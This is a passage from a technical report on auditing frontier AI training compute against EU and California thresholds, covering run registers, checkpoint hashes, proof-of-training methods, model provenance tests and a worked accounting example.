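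The Commission has a clearer route through the developer. Erben and colleagues note that it can request documents and information from the company that provides the AI model, which should let it obtain the developer's bills and job logs. They suggest comparing the hardware-based and model-based estimates and treating a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. That would catch only large errors. A developer could report half of its true total of 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, fall below the EU threshold and still be well within that margin.

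Erben and colleagues propose that developers voluntarily ask their cloud providers for usage data as proof of compliance. An auditor could compare the hours in that data with the developer's job records and ask about any that no job accounts for. This should reveal a large run on that cloud that is missing from the records, but not a run recorded with the wrong purpose. The check also works only if the auditor knows about every supplier. The Allen Institute, for example, generated data for Olmo 3 on a different cluster from the one it used for training. If the developer and the cloud provider are the same company, as at Google, the provider's confirmation is not independent.

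Some newer chips have a protected area that can run code confidentially and produce a signed statement about it, for example that a job used a particular data set. This allows more to be checked without exposing the customer's data. Heim and colleagues thought it might eventually let developers prove such facts to a regulator, but in 2024 nobody had fully tested it for this purpose on commercial systems. It would cover only jobs the developer had set up this way beforehand, so it could not reconstruct the history of an existing model.

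## Linking a job to a checkpoint

A cloud provider can confirm that 2,048 chips ran for nine days, but its records rarely show which model the chips were used to train. The developer's run register can show this, and if it includes the provider's job numbers, an auditor can compare the runs that produced a released model with the provider's bill. But the developer writes the register, so an outsider also needs ways to check that it is accurate.

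### What a register contains

The table shows an entry for an invented continued pre-training run on a model with 100 billion parameters. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose, recorded 2 March 2026 | Continue pre-training the base model on scientific text, for release |
| Provider's reference | Reservation R-2207, jobs 81140 to 81152 |
| Chips and time | 2,048 H100s, 3 to 11 March (442,368 GPU-hours) |
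| Input checkpoint | Hash 9f3c…e1b7, the output of the base run |
| Data version | Hash 5d20…88fa, including 200 billion private synthetic tokens from job 80977 |
| Parameters | 100 billion, all active and all trained |
| Tokens processed | 1.02 trillion, of which 1.00 trillion led to the output checkpoint |
| Output checkpoint | Hash 47ab…c30d |
| Outcome, recorded 12 March | Passed tests, and reinforcement-learning job 81533 started from it |

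The run crashed 12 times, so it appears as 13 jobs, and the chips had to repeat 20 billion tokens. The tokens that led to the output checkpoint took 6.0 × 10²³ FLOP, which is the model's total. Including the repeated work, the chips performed 6.12 × 10²³ FLOP, or 39% of what they could have done in 442,368 chip-hours. An auditor can calculate this percentage for every entry. A result of 90% would suggest that some hours are missing, while 5% would suggest that the chips were also doing something else.

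Job 80977, which generated the synthetic tokens, needs its own entry that gives the total number of tokens it generated, including those the developer rejected. Failed and abandoned runs need entries too, or the hours billed for them will be unexplained.

Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose a similar record in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*. It covers data, code, software versions, settings, type of chip, start and end times, and the hashes of the output files. The developer would sign the record digitally and attach it to the output's hash. They designed the record to protect companies from tampered models, so it lists neither the amount of compute nor the purpose of the run.

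### What a hash proves

Changing a single weight in a checkpoint gives a completely different hash, and with a modern hash function nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If the file on the serving machines has the hash 47ab…c30d, it is the file in the register.

The hash does not show how the developer made the file. A developer could take a checkpoint that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train and enter it as the output of a 10²⁴ FLOP run, and the hash would still match. A digital signature is evidence of who made the entry, and a third-party timestamp shows that the entry existed by a certain date, but a developer could get both for a false entry.

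Two files with different hashes can also contain almost the same model. Developers often convert weights to a lower-precision format before serving them, which changes the hash. The register therefore needs an entry for every conversion, averaging or merging step.

Hashes take up almost no space, so a developer can keep them indefinitely. Checkpoints are much larger, especially when they include the data needed to resume training, but an auditor needs them to re-run part of the training.

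### When to record the purpose

A job's stated purpose matters most when tracing the weights does not settle whether the job counts toward the model's compute total, such as when a developer generates text for an evaluation or fine-tunes ten copies of a model and releases the best. A developer that records the purpose after seeing that total can choose whichever label keeps the model below the threshold.

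The label is therefore most convincing if the developer records it before the job starts, in a form that cannot be changed later. The developer could send a hash of the entry to an auditor, who records the date without seeing the contents. If the entry for the ten copies read "same data, ten random seeds, release the best", the developer could not later argue convincingly that the nine unreleased runs were an experiment on data mixtures.

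*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for scientific research in which a researcher posts the data, model design, settings and procedure to a tamper-evident log before training. If a checker rejects the run, the researcher must post a new plan, and the log keeps both. Researchers can explore before posting a plan without recording anything. A compute register could not allow that, because exploratory runs are among those most likely to need a label.

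*What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) suggests that before a large training run, companies tell at least their governments how much compute they expect to use and when the run will start and end. Others could then check whether the compute, duration and data set size are consistent. Belfield argues that this would add little work because companies already have this information.

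Plans can also change for honest reasons. If a team later trains on text it generated for a test, it should add a new dated entry and leave the old one in place. The first entry is evidence of what the staff intended, and the data hashes of later training jobs show whether the text was used in training.

### Shavit's training transcripts

The best way to test an entry is to repeat part of the job. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that developers keep a training transcript for each run, made up of the training data in the order used, the settings (including the random seed) and a series of checkpoints. Inspectors would check it in four steps:

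1. Software built into each chip saves a hash of the weights in the chip's memory at random moments, on average once every ten days.
2. Inspectors choose chips at random and collect the hashes.
3. The developer supplies the transcript of the run that produced each hash.
4. On a cluster that both sides trust, the inspectors restart training from some of the checkpoints and see whether they arrive close to the next ones.

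Verifiers who repeat the training described in a transcript can expect only a close match to the checkpoint, because small rounding differences between chips make even honest repeats diverge. The hashes from the chips tie the transcript to the hardware. Without them, a developer could hand over a genuine transcript of a different, smaller run.

To enforce a limit of about 10²⁵ FLOP on a developer with 100,000 H100s, inspectors would need to sample about 770 chips a year. This would give them a 90% chance of catching a run of at least twice the limit within 30 days of its end. The developer would have to store the checkpoints, each of which can take up terabytes, and the inspectors would need enough chips to repeat parts of the training.

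Shavit also considers a developer that reports one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last one ended. To prevent this, Shavit suggests requiring every run to start from random weights that an inspector can regenerate from a short seed. But continued pre-training and fine-tuning legitimately start from older weights. For a legal compute total, the requirement would have to apply only to the first run in the chain, with matching hashes linking each later run to the one before it.

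Many chips already sold lacked the security features the proposal needed, and nobody had a proven way to tell a real transcript from a forged one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that logging weights on individual chips was still one to five years away.

### Proof of training data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) presents methods for spotting a forged transcript. Before training, the developer combines the hashes of all its training data to produce the random seed that sets the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one document would change both, which makes it very hard to find a different data set that would produce the same model if trained this way. The developer then trains as usual and saves checkpoints.

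A checker who receives the transcript does the following:

1. Recalculate the seed and confirm the starting weights and data order.
2. For each stretch between two checkpoints, test the model on 1% of the data. Models briefly remember text they have just seen, so the second checkpoint should predict that text unusually well.
3. Look for sudden jumps in the weights or in the model's error on text it has not seen.
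4. Repeat the training for any suspicious stretches and a few random ones, then compare the results with the saved checkpoints.

The memory tests require four sets of forward passes, each on 1% of the training data. A forward pass takes a third of the compute of training on the same data, so the tests take 4 × 1% × ⅓, or about 1.3% of the original compute. Repeating one in every 50 stretches of training would add another 2%. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the whole check would take about 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP.

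| False claim | What the checks find |
|---|---|
| Joining the start of one run to the end of another | The weights jump, and the model has no memory of the earlier data |
| Inventing checkpoints between two real ones | The model has no memory of the data it supposedly trained on |
| Claiming more training than took place | The memory test flags missing data, and repeating the stretch confirms it |
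| Hiding extra training data | The memory test finds nothing, and only repeating an affected stretch reveals it |

Hiding extra data matters most for a compute threshold, because it lowers the reported total. If the developer spreads the extra data over the whole run, repeating a few random stretches should reveal it. If the developer puts it all in one stretch, the weights may move suspiciously far. This happened in experiments when Choi and colleagues added 50% more of the same kind of text to one stretch, or 5% of computer code. The method can miss a modest amount of extra data in a few stretches. A developer probably could not hide half of a 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP run this way, but it might be able to hide the last few per cent that took a model over 10²⁵ FLOP.

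*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that compute accounting limits how much computing a developer could have used to forge a transcript. If the declared runs explain nearly all the rented hours in the cloud provider's records, little computing was left for making a convincing fake, unless the developer had another supplier.

Choi and colleagues trained their own 124-million-parameter test model on 8.8 billion tokens. That took about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, 1.5 million times less than the EU threshold. They also tested the memory effect on public models with up to 1 billion parameters, and it became clearer as models grew. Their protocol does not cover reinforcement learning in which the model generates its data during training, because the developer cannot fix that data in advance.

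### Tests on larger models

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, tested a method on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. At every update, their software adds a short fingerprint of the weights, the optimiser's state and the data to a signed log. It also repeats a random 1% of the updates while training continues. With this method, training a model with 2 billion parameters took up to 19% longer and used up to 11% more memory. The same slowdown could add up to 190,000 GPU-hours to a job of a million.

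Repeating randomly chosen updates makes it hard to hide extra training. If each update has a 1% chance of being checked, a developer that slips in 300 false ones has about a 5% chance of escaping detection (0.99³⁰⁰). In the experiments, the method reliably detected added data, which the memory tests of Choi and colleagues did not. But it works only if the developer cannot tamper with the program that signs the log. That program must also run from the start of training, so the method cannot recover the history of an existing model.

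*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check fine-tuning, tested on models including Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters. The company doing the training saves evidence at intervals, and a committee later repeats the training for a random selection of those intervals. Saving evidence every 2,000 steps instead of every step cut the amount stored by a factor of almost 2,000. The checks added 14.3% to the computing and caught every case in which the company skipped a tenth of each batch, reused old updates or secretly used less precise arithmetic.

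Rounding differences can also make honest training fail such a check. Su and colleagues measured how often this happened on ten types of GPU. With their wider tolerance, the check falsely rejected at most 0.1% of intervals when they changed the text length or the layers being trained, and 1.1% when they changed the data set. Even at 0.1%, an audit of 100 intervals would wrongly flag about one honest run in ten. A failed interval should therefore lead to a second check before anyone accuses the developer.

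The number of segments to repeat depends on how much of the run was fabricated. Nguyen and colleagues give the chance of catching a fabricated run as at least 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ, where s is the share of segments that are fabricated and k is the number checked. If a developer has invented a tenth of the segments, checking 20 gives an 88% chance of finding at least one. The paper's experiments, on models with at most 500,000 parameters, also showed why repeating the work is necessary. When a forger copied statistics from genuine training, none of the statistical detectors tested detected the forgery.

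*Verde* (2025) describes a way to reduce the computation needed to settle a dispute between two parties who ran the same training job and got different results. They compare the hashes of their checkpoints to find where they first disagree, then repeat only that stretch with more frequent checkpoints, until they have narrowed the disagreement to a single step. With about 100 checkpoints at each level, they repeat less than 1.1% of the training. But someone must first pay for a second full run, which is unrealistic for a model near a legal threshold.

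None of these experiments comes close to 10²⁵ FLOP. Checking a sample should work the same way for a larger run, but the experiments did not cover frontier training's combination of thousands of chips, frequent crashes and a growing share of reinforcement learning.

### Keeping the data secret

Anyone who repeats a training run needs the data and weights, which developers rarely want to share. A cryptographic proof could in principle confirm the training without revealing either, but generating one is far too slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, a small image-recognition network. At that rate, proving the 18,000 steps in Choi and colleagues' test run would take about six months.

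Liang and colleagues instead have the developer prove how well a model performs. The developer commits to a checkpoint, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves the model's score on it. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. Such a proof could confirm that a checkpoint in the register has a certain ability, but not how much compute it took to train.

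### Rejected samples

A training transcript leaves out rejected samples, although the compute used to generate them counts toward the EU total. To support the full figure, the developer needs to keep the rejected text, or at least the prompts, random seeds and checkpoint used to generate it.

An auditor could then check a sample with little compute. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) estimates that recomputing 3,200 sequences of 6,000 tokens from a model with 100 billion active parameters takes about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. That is 0.002% of the compute for generating a trillion tokens with the same model. A match would show that a particular checkpoint generated the sampled text, but not that the developer had declared all the text it generated, so the auditor would still have to look for unexplained hours on the bill.

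*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a possible design for future chips, in which a secure processor beside each chip would attach a "receipt" to every result showing how much computing had gone into it. Adding up the receipts back to the random starting weights would give a model's total. A companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), estimates that a log covering a million sources would take only about 30 megabytes. The log would also have to record data that entered from outside, or a developer could generate text elsewhere and leave out the compute used to produce it. Someone would still have to subtract work that the law excludes, such as recomputed activations.

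### Testing whether one model descends from another

An auditor can sometimes check a model's registered ancestry from the weights alone. If a developer claims to have trained a model from random weights but actually started from an older model, the new model's compute total would omit the compute used to train the older one. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed et al., 2025) presents a statistical test for such cases.

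The test starts by assuming that the two models were trained independently. The units inside a network's layers have no natural order, so shuffling them along with their connections leaves the model's outputs unchanged. Independent training runs would put matching units in the same positions only by chance. The auditor measures how similar the two models are, then shuffles one of them many times, measuring again after each shuffle. If the original pair is more similar than nearly all the shuffled pairs, the models are probably related.

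The auditor sets the false-alarm rate by choosing a cut-off. At a rate of 1%, the test will wrongly link about one in 100 independent pairs, so comparing a model with 1,000 independent models would produce about ten false matches. A search that broad needs a much stricter cut-off. A developer could also shuffle its model's units to hide a link, in which case the auditor needs a different version of the test that first matches up the units.

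Heavy further training does not necessarily remove the evidence. The test still linked the mathematics model Llemma to Meta's Llama 2 after 750 billion more tokens, equal to 37.5% of Llama 2's original training and slightly above the EU's one-third threshold. It also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, came from Llama 2. Cursor's training of Composer 2 was eight times heavier than Llemma's relative to the base model, so the Llemma result does not show whether the test would work on Composer 2.

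If the weights are secret, an auditor can compare the two models' answers. The method in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) sends many varied prompts to both models and checks whether they agree more often than unrelated models do. It relies on fine-tuning changing the original model only slightly, so heavy further training should make it less reliable. Distillation could also produce a false match, because a student may give similar answers to its teacher without reusing the weights. Only reuse would add the teacher's training compute to the student's EU total.

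Neither test can measure compute. The distance between two sets of weights depends on the learning rate, the data and the training method as well as the amount of training, so a short run with a high learning rate can move the weights further than a long run with a low one. Compute used on rejected samples and abandoned stretches of training leaves no trace in the weights. A match also does not show which model came first, since two models fine-tuned from the same base are related too. The tests can therefore reveal that a run is missing from the register, but its size has to come from the developer's records.

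### What EU documentation already requires

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep the technical documentation listed in Annex XI and give it to regulators on request. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, includes a model documentation form for recording this information. The table compares Annex XI and the form with a run register.

| Information | Annex XI and the Code's form | Run register |
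|---|---|---|
| Identity of the released model | Name and version, with evidence of authenticity such as a hash where available | Hash of every checkpoint |
| Earlier models it builds on | Names of the models | Hash of each run's input checkpoint |
| Training process | General description of the main stages | One entry per job |
| Training data | Type, source and amount | Data version and tokens for each job, with links to the jobs that generated any of it |
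| Compute | Total for the model and how the provider measured it | Figures needed to calculate each job's FLOP |
| Time | Total training time | Start and end of each job, with the cloud provider's reference |
| Purpose and outcome of each job | Not required | Recorded before and after the job |
| Abandoned runs and rejected samples | No separate list required | Included |

The EU documents describe a finished model, so a provider can complete them correctly without linking any figure to a cloud bill. The most important missing fields are the provider's job numbers, the input and output hashes for each run, and a purpose recorded in advance. The documents also lack a list of excluded work, so a regulator cannot see how much compute the provider left out or why.

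Companies that build on someone else's model receive even less information, because Annex XII, which lists what a provider must tell them, does not include training compute. A company that fine-tunes the model may therefore have no official figure to use in the EU's one-third test. If Annex XII also required the base model's total training compute and the hash of its released checkpoint, the company would have the figure and could confirm which model it applies to.

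## Working out one account under both sets of rules

Suppose a company rents H100s from one cloud provider for a year and receives a bill for 277 million GPU-hours, equal to about 31,700 chips running continuously. During that year it trains and releases one large language model. Its run register divides the hours among ten activities. The table gives the compute for each in units of 10²⁵ FLOP, so the EU threshold is 1 and California's is 10.

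| Activity | GPU-hours (millions) | Utilisation | Compute (10²⁵ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 28.1 | 40% | 4.0 |
| Failed run | 10.5 | 40% | 1.5 |
| Pre-training | 42.1 | 40% | 6.0 |
| Continued pre-training | 5.6 | 40% | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement-learning updates | 4.2 | 40% | 0.6 |
| Reinforcement-learning rollouts | 33.7 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Generating private synthetic data | 56.2 | 10% | 2.0 |
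| Evaluation | 8.4 | 10% | 0.3 |
| Fine-tuning another company's model | 4.2 | 40% | 0.6 |
| Serving | 84.3 | 10% | 3.0 |
| Total | 277 | 20% on average | 20.0 |

Each line uses the hardware formula. At its peak speed of 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s, an H100 would perform 3.56 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour. At 40% utilisation it performs 1.42 × 10¹⁸, and at 10% it performs 3.56 × 10¹⁷. The pre-training run's 42.1 million H100-hours, at 40% utilisation, therefore come to 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A cluster of 20,000 chips would finish the run in about 88 days.

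If 7% of the hours on a real bill were idle, as in Dean and Larsen's example disclosure, the total would rise to 298 million hours for the same amount of computing. A real account may also include several types of chip, in which case the European Commission suggests averaging their peak speeds, weighted by the number of each type. Calculating each type separately is safer if, for example, the older chips serve customers while the newer ones are used for training.

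### Why utilisation differs so much

In training, chips process many tokens at once, so they use each weight they read from memory in many calculations. When a model writes an answer, it produces one token at a time, and the chips have to read the weights again for each token.

A 16-bit weight takes up 2 bytes and needs 2 FLOP per token, which is 1 FLOP per byte for each answer in progress. An H100 can read about 3.35 × 10¹² bytes and perform 989 × 10¹² FLOP a second, or about 295 FLOP per byte, so it would have to work on about 295 answers at once to keep its arithmetic units fully busy. With 30 answers, utilisation cannot exceed about 10%. The true figure is lower because the chip must also read stored information about the earlier part of each answer.

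Utilisation therefore depends on how many answers the chips generate at once. A developer can choose large batches when it generates training data, but customer traffic limits batch size when it serves the model. Measured utilisation might be 10% for serving and 25% for data generation. Hardware failures affect utilisation much less. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that failures every three hours reduced it by only about 1% when Meta trained Llama 3.

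A reviewer who had only the bill and assumed 40% throughout would get 39.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly double the true total of 20.0, because the four activities that run at 10% would be counted as 26.0 instead of 6.5.

The calculation needs a separate utilisation figure for each kind of job. The correct average for the whole account, 20%, gives the right total, but it makes pre-training appear to have taken 3.0 instead of 6.0, and serving 6.1 instead of 3.0.

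For initial screening, the Frontier Model Forum accepts a rougher method that multiplies the time the chips ran by their peak speed. For this account, the result is 98.7, almost five times the compute the chips performed. The method could be enough to screen out a small company, but it is of little use in assessing this one.

### The EU total

Five activities count toward the released model under the Commission's guidelines:

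6.0 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 1.2 + 2.0 = 10.6

The total is 1.06 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than ten times the EU threshold. It is 1.1 × 10²⁶ when rounded to two significant figures for the notification.

The other half of the account is excluded only if the register supports two facts. The pre-training run must have started from random weights, not from a checkpoint of the failed run or an experiment. The company also must not have trained the model on text from its experiments, its evaluations or its customers' sessions. If it had trained on a tenth of the answers it served, the compute for generating those answers would count as well.

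None of these facts could change the model's status in the EU, because pre-training alone is six times the threshold, but they can change the figure the company has to report. Errors in the excluded lines don't affect that figure. For example, if the experiments actually ran at 20% utilisation, they used 2.0 instead of 4.0, and the model's total would still be 10.6.

The 0.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP used for fine-tuning counts toward another model, and the company has to apply the EU's one-third test to it separately. If the base model took more than 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the fine-tuning used less than a third of that, and the company normally has no provider duties. If the base model has systemic risk and the company cannot estimate that model's training compute, the fallback limit is 0.33 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The fine-tuning exceeds that limit, so the company becomes the provider of the modified model.

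### The California total

If the continued pre-training was material, the stages that California's definition names total 8.6, below the threshold of 10. Adding the synthetic data, which the definition does not mention, raises the total to 10.6, above the threshold.

| Activity | EU | California, named stages | California, with synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
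| Continued pre-training | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement-learning updates | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Reinforcement-learning rollouts | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Private synthetic data | 2.0 | – | 2.0 |
| Total | 10.6 | 8.6 | 10.6 |
| Threshold | 1 | 10 | 10 |

The company therefore has to decide whether "shall include", in the statute's text on AGORA, introduces a complete list or a minimum. This is a legal question, so better measurement cannot settle it. The cautious course is to treat the model as a frontier model and publish the required report. The same question will arise in Illinois and under the act published by the New York State Senate.

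The failed run could also decide the outcome, because adding its 1.5 to the named stages gives 10.1, just above the threshold, even without synthetic data. If the pre-training run had loaded a late checkpoint from the failed run, most of that 1.5 would count toward the model's training. So a reviewer should ask for the pre-training run's starting weights before debating what "include" means.

Assuming 40% utilisation for every job would also give the wrong answer under California law. The 33.7 million hours of rollouts would count as 4.8 instead of 1.2, raising the total for the named stages from 8.6 to 12.2. The model would then appear to exceed the threshold even on the company's preferred reading of the law.

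### An estimate good enough for the EU

The two California totals, 8.6 and 10.6, differ by 2.0, which is less than the EU's 30% margin on either one (about 2.6 and 3.2). If the company reports 10.6 to the Commission, the report is accurate enough as long as the true figure is between 7.4 and 13.8. The model is so far above the EU threshold that its status is the same anywhere in that range.

In California, the same range extends well above and below the threshold of 10. The company estimates the named stages at 8.6, so to show that they are below 10, it must be sure that the true figure is no more than 16% higher. The larger total is 10.6, so to show that it is above 10, a reviewer must be sure that the true figure is no more than about 6% lower. California sets no margin, so a company whose estimate proves wrong cannot rely on the EU's.

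Some shortcuts that are reasonable elsewhere are too coarse here, such as leaving out attention. If counting attention added about 7%, as for Llama 3.1 405B, this model's named stages would rise to 9.2, still below the threshold but with less room for other errors. Another is the 20% allowance that Erben and colleagues propose for untracked operations. It could exempt the synthetic data, which make up 19% of 10.6 and determine the result in California.

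### A smaller model that crosses only in the EU

Suppose the company also trained a smaller model that year, which added 16.1 million GPU-hours to the bill. Updating its weights took 0.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Using the large model to generate private training data for it took another 0.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The smaller model's EU total is 1.1, just above the threshold of 1, and it would be 0.7 without the synthetic data. The total excludes the large model's own training compute because the smaller model did not reuse its weights. In California the total is 0.7 or 1.1, depending on whether the synthetic data count, and both figures are far below the threshold of 10. Synthetic data therefore affect the large model's status only in California and the smaller model's only in the EU.

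Data generation took 36% of the smaller model's compute but 70% of its GPU-hours (11.2 million), so the total depends heavily on the utilisation assumed for those hours. At 10% utilisation, data generation took 0.4. At 7% it would have taken 0.28, and the total would fall to 0.98. A company this close to the threshold should count the tokens its model generated instead of relying on an assumed utilisation.

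How the hours were used matters as much, and the cloud provider usually cannot confirm it. If the company recorded the 11.2 million hours as serving, its serving total would rise by only 13%, and the smaller model would appear below the threshold.

### Comparing the two estimates

The company can check these hardware-based figures against the model-based formula, which the Commission calls architecture-based. Suppose the large model is dense and has 500 billion parameters, and an earlier model of the same size generated its synthetic data.

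| Activity | Tokens (trillions) | FLOP per parameter per token | Compute (10²⁵ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 20 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Continued pre-training | 2.7 | 6 | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement-learning updates | 2 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Reinforcement-learning rollouts | 12 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Private synthetic data | 20 | 2 | 2.0 |

The two methods agree here because the account is invented. In the 23 real pairs that Erben and colleagues examined, the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. They also cite an Epoch AI comparison in which the estimates differed by at most a factor of two, even when some inputs were guesses. The 23 pairs came from developers' public disclosures, so a reviewer with job records should expect closer agreement.

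A comparison is useful only if both figures cover the same work. The reviewer's 39.5 for the whole account is 3.7 times the model's 10.6. The difference comes from using the wrong utilisation and counting work that does not belong to the model, although it could be mistaken for serious under-reporting. A utilisation figure that includes recomputed activations would also inflate the hardware estimate.

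Number formats can cause a similar error. The same chips may run rollouts in 8-bit arithmetic and updates in 16-bit. Erben and colleagues say Nvidia's tools cannot measure utilisation separately for processes that share a chip. They recommend using the smallest format's peak speed for all of that work, and accept that this may overestimate the total. If the company doubled the peak speed but kept the same utilisation figures, the figure for reinforcement learning would rise from 1.8 to 3.6, and the total for California's named stages from 8.6 to 10.4. Measuring the two kinds of work separately would avoid this, but running them on separate chips can slow the job down.

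Even a typical difference between the two estimates can hide a lot of computing. Suppose the bill shows 59 million hours for the machines assigned to pre-training. At 40% utilisation that is 8.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while the token count gives 6.0 × 10²⁵, a ratio of 1.4. The scheduler's log might show that the extra 17 million hours went to the failed run and idle time. Without the log, the gap of 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP could equally be the training of an undeclared model with more than twice the compute of the EU threshold.

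The hardware estimate normally includes everything the chips did, so it should be higher than the model-based estimate. If it is clearly lower, the likely causes are missing hours, an outdated utilisation figure or a peak speed for the wrong number format. The model-based estimate may also be too high, for instance because it includes the inactive parameters of a mixture-of-experts model.

### When agreement proves little

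Developers usually calculate utilisation by multiplying the tokens processed per second by 6 × P, where P is the number of parameters, and dividing by the chips' peak speed. If the company then multiplies its GPU-hours by that utilisation, it gets the model-based estimate back, so the two figures will match even if the token count is wrong.

A better check is to calculate the utilisation implied by the hours on the provider's bill and the tokens in the training logs. For the pre-training run this gives 40%, well within the usual 20% to 60%. But if the company had reported only 10 trillion of its 20 trillion tokens, the result would be 20%, which is still within the usual range. The reviewer should also compare the result with the company's other runs on the same chips. A final run at 20% would be odd if the experiments reached 40%, since a company has the most reason to tune its largest run.

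Energy records are another way to check the hours. An H100 has a maximum rated power of 700 watts, so the chips alone could use up to about 29 million kilowatt-hours over 42.1 million hours. If the company's meters showed much more than that after allowing for cooling and other equipment, some hours might be missing from the register. Erben and colleagues suggest using energy figures this way, but warn that comparing a provider's own figures with one another cannot reliably detect fraud.

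They also propose that regulators compare the geometric mean of the two estimates (the square root of their product) with the threshold. The annex to their study recommends the harmonic mean instead. If the model-based figure for California's named stages were 8.6 and the hardware figure were 1.4 times higher, at 12.0, the geometric mean would be 10.2 and the harmonic mean just over 10.0. Both means would exceed the threshold, although the hardware figure might be high only because it included about 24 million idle hours, counted at 40% utilisation.

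Averaging two estimates is a poor substitute for finding out why they differ. It is more useful when the cause remains unknown and the model is far from a threshold. If the true figure lies between the estimates, their geometric mean is guaranteed to be within 30% of it, the accuracy the Commission expects, only when the larger estimate is at most 1.69 (1.3²) times the smaller. Neither the Commission nor California has adopted an averaging rule.

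### A reviewer's checklist

Erben and colleagues list the records a provider should keep for verification: cluster specifications for each stage, utilisation, training time, the model's architecture, and the method and assumptions behind the estimate. They would accept cluster-wide averages, because separate logs for 100,000 chips would be unmanageable. A reviewer who starts from a cloud account also needs records of the work the company left out of its estimate.

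The reviewer should judge unexplained hours by how much training they could contain. At 40% utilisation, 7 million H100-hours are enough to train a model at the EU threshold, yet they make up only 2.5% of this bill. A rule that ignored gaps below 5% would miss two such models.

Customer invoices can help check the serving hours. The 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP of serving corresponds to about 30 trillion tokens if customers used the 500-billion-parameter model. If the company had recorded the smaller model's data generation as serving, its machines would have processed 34 trillion tokens, but customers would have paid for only 30 trillion. Free users and the company's staff could account for some of such a gap, so the reviewer also needs their usage data.

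The limits in the table are rules of thumb based on this account and the evidence above. They have no legal force, and a model close to a threshold needs stricter limits.

| What to request | Ordinary gap | Gap that needs an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Bills and contracts from every compute supplier | Idle hours that match the scheduler's log | 7 million or more H100-hours that match no job |
| Run register and scheduler logs | One run that appears as many jobs because of crashes | A pre-training run with no record of its starting weights |
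| Utilisation for each kind of job, with the peak speed and number format used | 20% to 60% for training and much less for generation | One figure for every job, or a final run far below similar experiments |
| Parameter and token counts for each stage | A difference of about 7% from leaving out attention | A count of generated tokens that leaves out rejected text |
| Hardware-based and model-based estimates for the same work | A factor of up to about 1.4, with a plausible cause | A factor above 1.7, or a hardware figure clearly below the model-based one |
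| Serving records and customer usage | Free use and internal use that the company has logged | Trillions of generated tokens with no known user |
| A list of excluded work, with reasons and output files | EU and state totals that differ only by listed items | An excluded run whose checkpoints or text the company cannot trace |
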